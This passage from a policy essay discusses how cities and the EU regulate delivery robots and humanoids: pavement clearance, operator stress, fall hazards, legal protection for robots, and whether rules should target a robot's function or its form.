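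The city's new rules require robots always to yield and not to loiter for more than 30 minutes unless they are collecting or delivering food. The time limit doesn't help someone who wants to get past a robot right away. A better rule would set a minimum clear width that a robot must leave, which an inspector could check with a tape measure, and require the robot to retreat to a wider spot if it can't leave that much room.

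### What a friendly face can't do

Chicago gives some reason to doubt Knight's hope that good design may spare lawmakers a conflict. Serve gives each of its robots a name, such as Cassius or Sandra, and headlights that resemble eyes. Axios called the robots "cute" but reported that some residents were tiring of them. Nobody compared them with robots without eyes, so opposition might have been even stronger without that feature. But people complained about space, accidents, jobs and privacy, and making a robot look friendly does not stop it from blocking the pavement.

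Knight also considered how robots move, writing that a hospital robot would need to weave through people in a socially appropriate way, and she wanted policymakers to act early. A robot that kept to the edge of the pavement and reversed for wheelchairs would probably have drawn fewer complaints in Coral Gables. But Anderson said she had been talking to the company for months without seeing any improvement. The company also had a safety reason for the design that wheelchair users found obstructive. A large part of the purpose of regulation is to settle such conflicts between designers and pedestrians.

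Rules for delivery robots depend heavily on local politics, as two cities in Los Angeles County show. Restaurant Business reported that Glendale paused its delivery robots in 2026, although its mayor called a moratorium a "knee-jerk reaction". *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (Martin-Straw, 2026) reports that Culver City approved a one-year pilot in August after hearing from the robot companies Coco and Serve. Serve was also operating in Glendale, so the robots' looks are unlikely to explain the opposite decisions.

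### Stress and contact at work

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to reduce psychological stress on operators to the minimum possible. The 2006 directive it replaces already imposes this duty, but the new regulation also addresses stress alongside the risk of contact with moving parts. Manufacturers must adapt their precautions to whether people only share a space with the machine or interact with it directly.

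For machines that learn and act with some autonomy, the regulation requires makers, where relevant, to ensure that the machine responds to people appropriately and tells operators what it is about to do. Words, gestures, facial expressions and body movement are listed only as examples of how to respond, so a factory arm with no face could comply by turning towards the next bin before reaching for it. The duty to reduce operators' stress protects people who work with the machine. A pedestrian who is nervous of a delivery robot isn't its operator and would have to rely on the more general wording about contact.

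The regulation sets no numerical limit for stress, so someone has to decide how to measure it. Makers can't assume that human features will relax people, because the pooled studies found no reliable gain in perceived safety from such features. Slowing the machine down is more promising. In a small experiment by Dana Kulic and Elizabeth Croft, people who watched an industrial arm felt more anxious the faster it moved. A maker could test several speeds and distances with the workers who will use the machine.

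Regulators need to test for physical danger separately from how safe people feel, because a worker can feel calm beside a robot arm that would break her wrist if it hit her. A tester can run the arm into a force sensor placed where her hand would be. For a delivery robot, testers could measure its stopping distance and have wheelchair users and blind pedestrians try to get past it.

Humanoids are harder to test because the usual safe response to a fault, stopping the machine and cutting the power, makes a two-legged robot fall over. A factory arm with its brakes on stays where it is, but a humanoid may fall onto the person the stop was supposed to protect. The fall releases at most mgh of energy, where m is the robot's mass, g is the strength of gravity and h is the height of the robot's centre of mass. A 70-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up can therefore release up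 to about 620 joules by falling from a standstill, three times the energy of Washington's heaviest delivery robot at full speed.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards or cybersecurity. In 2025 an international committee was working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. China's proposed standards for humanoids also cover mechanical safety, but they are at an early stage. For now, a factory that buys a humanoid has to rely more on its own risk assessment than one that buys a robot arm.

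### Should the law protect robots?

Robots also need some protection from people. Chicago's records for December 2025 include three Serve robots that someone flipped, one during a delivery. Ordinary property law already covers most such cases. A person who breaks a company's robot has damaged company property, and the company can go to the police or sue for the repairs. Whether the robot had eyes would not affect the liability of the attackers in Philadelphia.

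Property law doesn't stop people from abusing robots they own. In 2012 Kate Darling proposed limited protection for social robots, modelled on laws against cruelty to animals. She argued that people protect the animals they feel for, with little regard for consistency, and may come to feel the same way about robots. She also drew on Immanuel Kant's argument that someone who is cruel to animals becomes more callous towards people.

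Knight similarly cites the ethicist John Hooker, who told her robot ethics class that hurting a robot may not be wrong in itself but reflects poorly on us if we regard it as a social being. She compares this with stopping small children from hurting ants so that they don't go on to bite their classmates. Participants in Darling's workshop behaved as though hurting a robot mattered, and damaged a robotic dinosaur only after the organizers threatened to destroy all the dinosaurs.

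However, the argument depends on abusing robots making people crueller, and the experiments don't show that it does. In Darling's mallet study, compassionate people hesitated longer before hitting the robot, but that doesn't show that hitting robots makes people less compassionate. To find that out, researchers would have to follow people who had mistreated robots and people who hadn't, and compare how the two groups later treated others.

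Animal cruelty laws also have a stronger justification than their effect on human character. A dog can suffer, so beating it would be wrong even if the owner were gentle with everyone else, but that reason does not apply to a delivery robot.

If some robots could one day suffer, a law based on sympathy might still protect the wrong ones. Yang's viewers were less angry about the abuse of the six-legged robot than about the abuse of the two upright ones. They may have been reacting to the robots' bodies or to the abusers' apparent motives, but they knew nothing about the robots' inner workings. A law that copied these reactions would protect a humanoid robot that felt nothing and ignore a plain box that could feel pain. It would also let a company gain legal protection for its machines by giving them faces.

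A legislature worried about the effect on bystanders could address that effect directly. If someone scares children by smashing a robot in front of them, public-order law can punish him for frightening them, and the court doesn't have to decide what the robot is.

### Rules by function and rules by form

A rule based on function and risk applies to any machine that does a certain job or creates a certain danger, whatever its shape. Washington's law mostly works this way, since it covers electric machines intended mainly to carry goods on pavements. Adding arms and a head to a delivery robot doesn't exempt it from the speed limit. If lawmakers had written separate rules for box-shaped and humanoid robots, they would have had to revisit them whenever someone built a delivery robot that combined the two forms.

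Rules that apply to all robots, whatever they look like, direct attention to what harms people. A robot blocking the pavement is the same problem for a wheelchair user whether it is a box, a box with eyes or a humanoid. Rules on speed, insurance and how much pavement must stay clear can apply to all three, and so can a rule that companies report blocked pavements. Camera rules should also cover all three, since a plain box can record as much as a humanoid.

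But a law written with one shape of robot in mind may work badly for another. Washington requires brakes that bring a robot to a controlled stop, which is simple for a machine on six wheels. For a humanoid, stopping safely also means staying upright or falling without hurting anyone. A 70-kilogram humanoid would exceed Washington's weight limit, but a lighter one might meet it and still be dangerous if it toppled. Because this risk comes from the robot's form, lawmakers have good reason to write a rule for it.

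Lifelike skin and a human voice may also justify special rules, because they can lead people to mistake a robot for a person. Eyes may justify them too, though less obviously. Knight notes that pedestrians often make eye contact with drivers before crossing a road. If a robot's headlights look like eyes, a pedestrian may think it has seen her because they point at her, even though its sensors are elsewhere. A regulator could require makers to test whether people draw that conclusion and, if they do, to make the eyes match what the robot has detected.

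In each of these cases, the rule can name the feature that causes the problem. The term "humanoid" is a poor substitute because a humanoid on a heavy wheeled base may be in no danger of falling, and a talking head with lifelike eyes has no legs.
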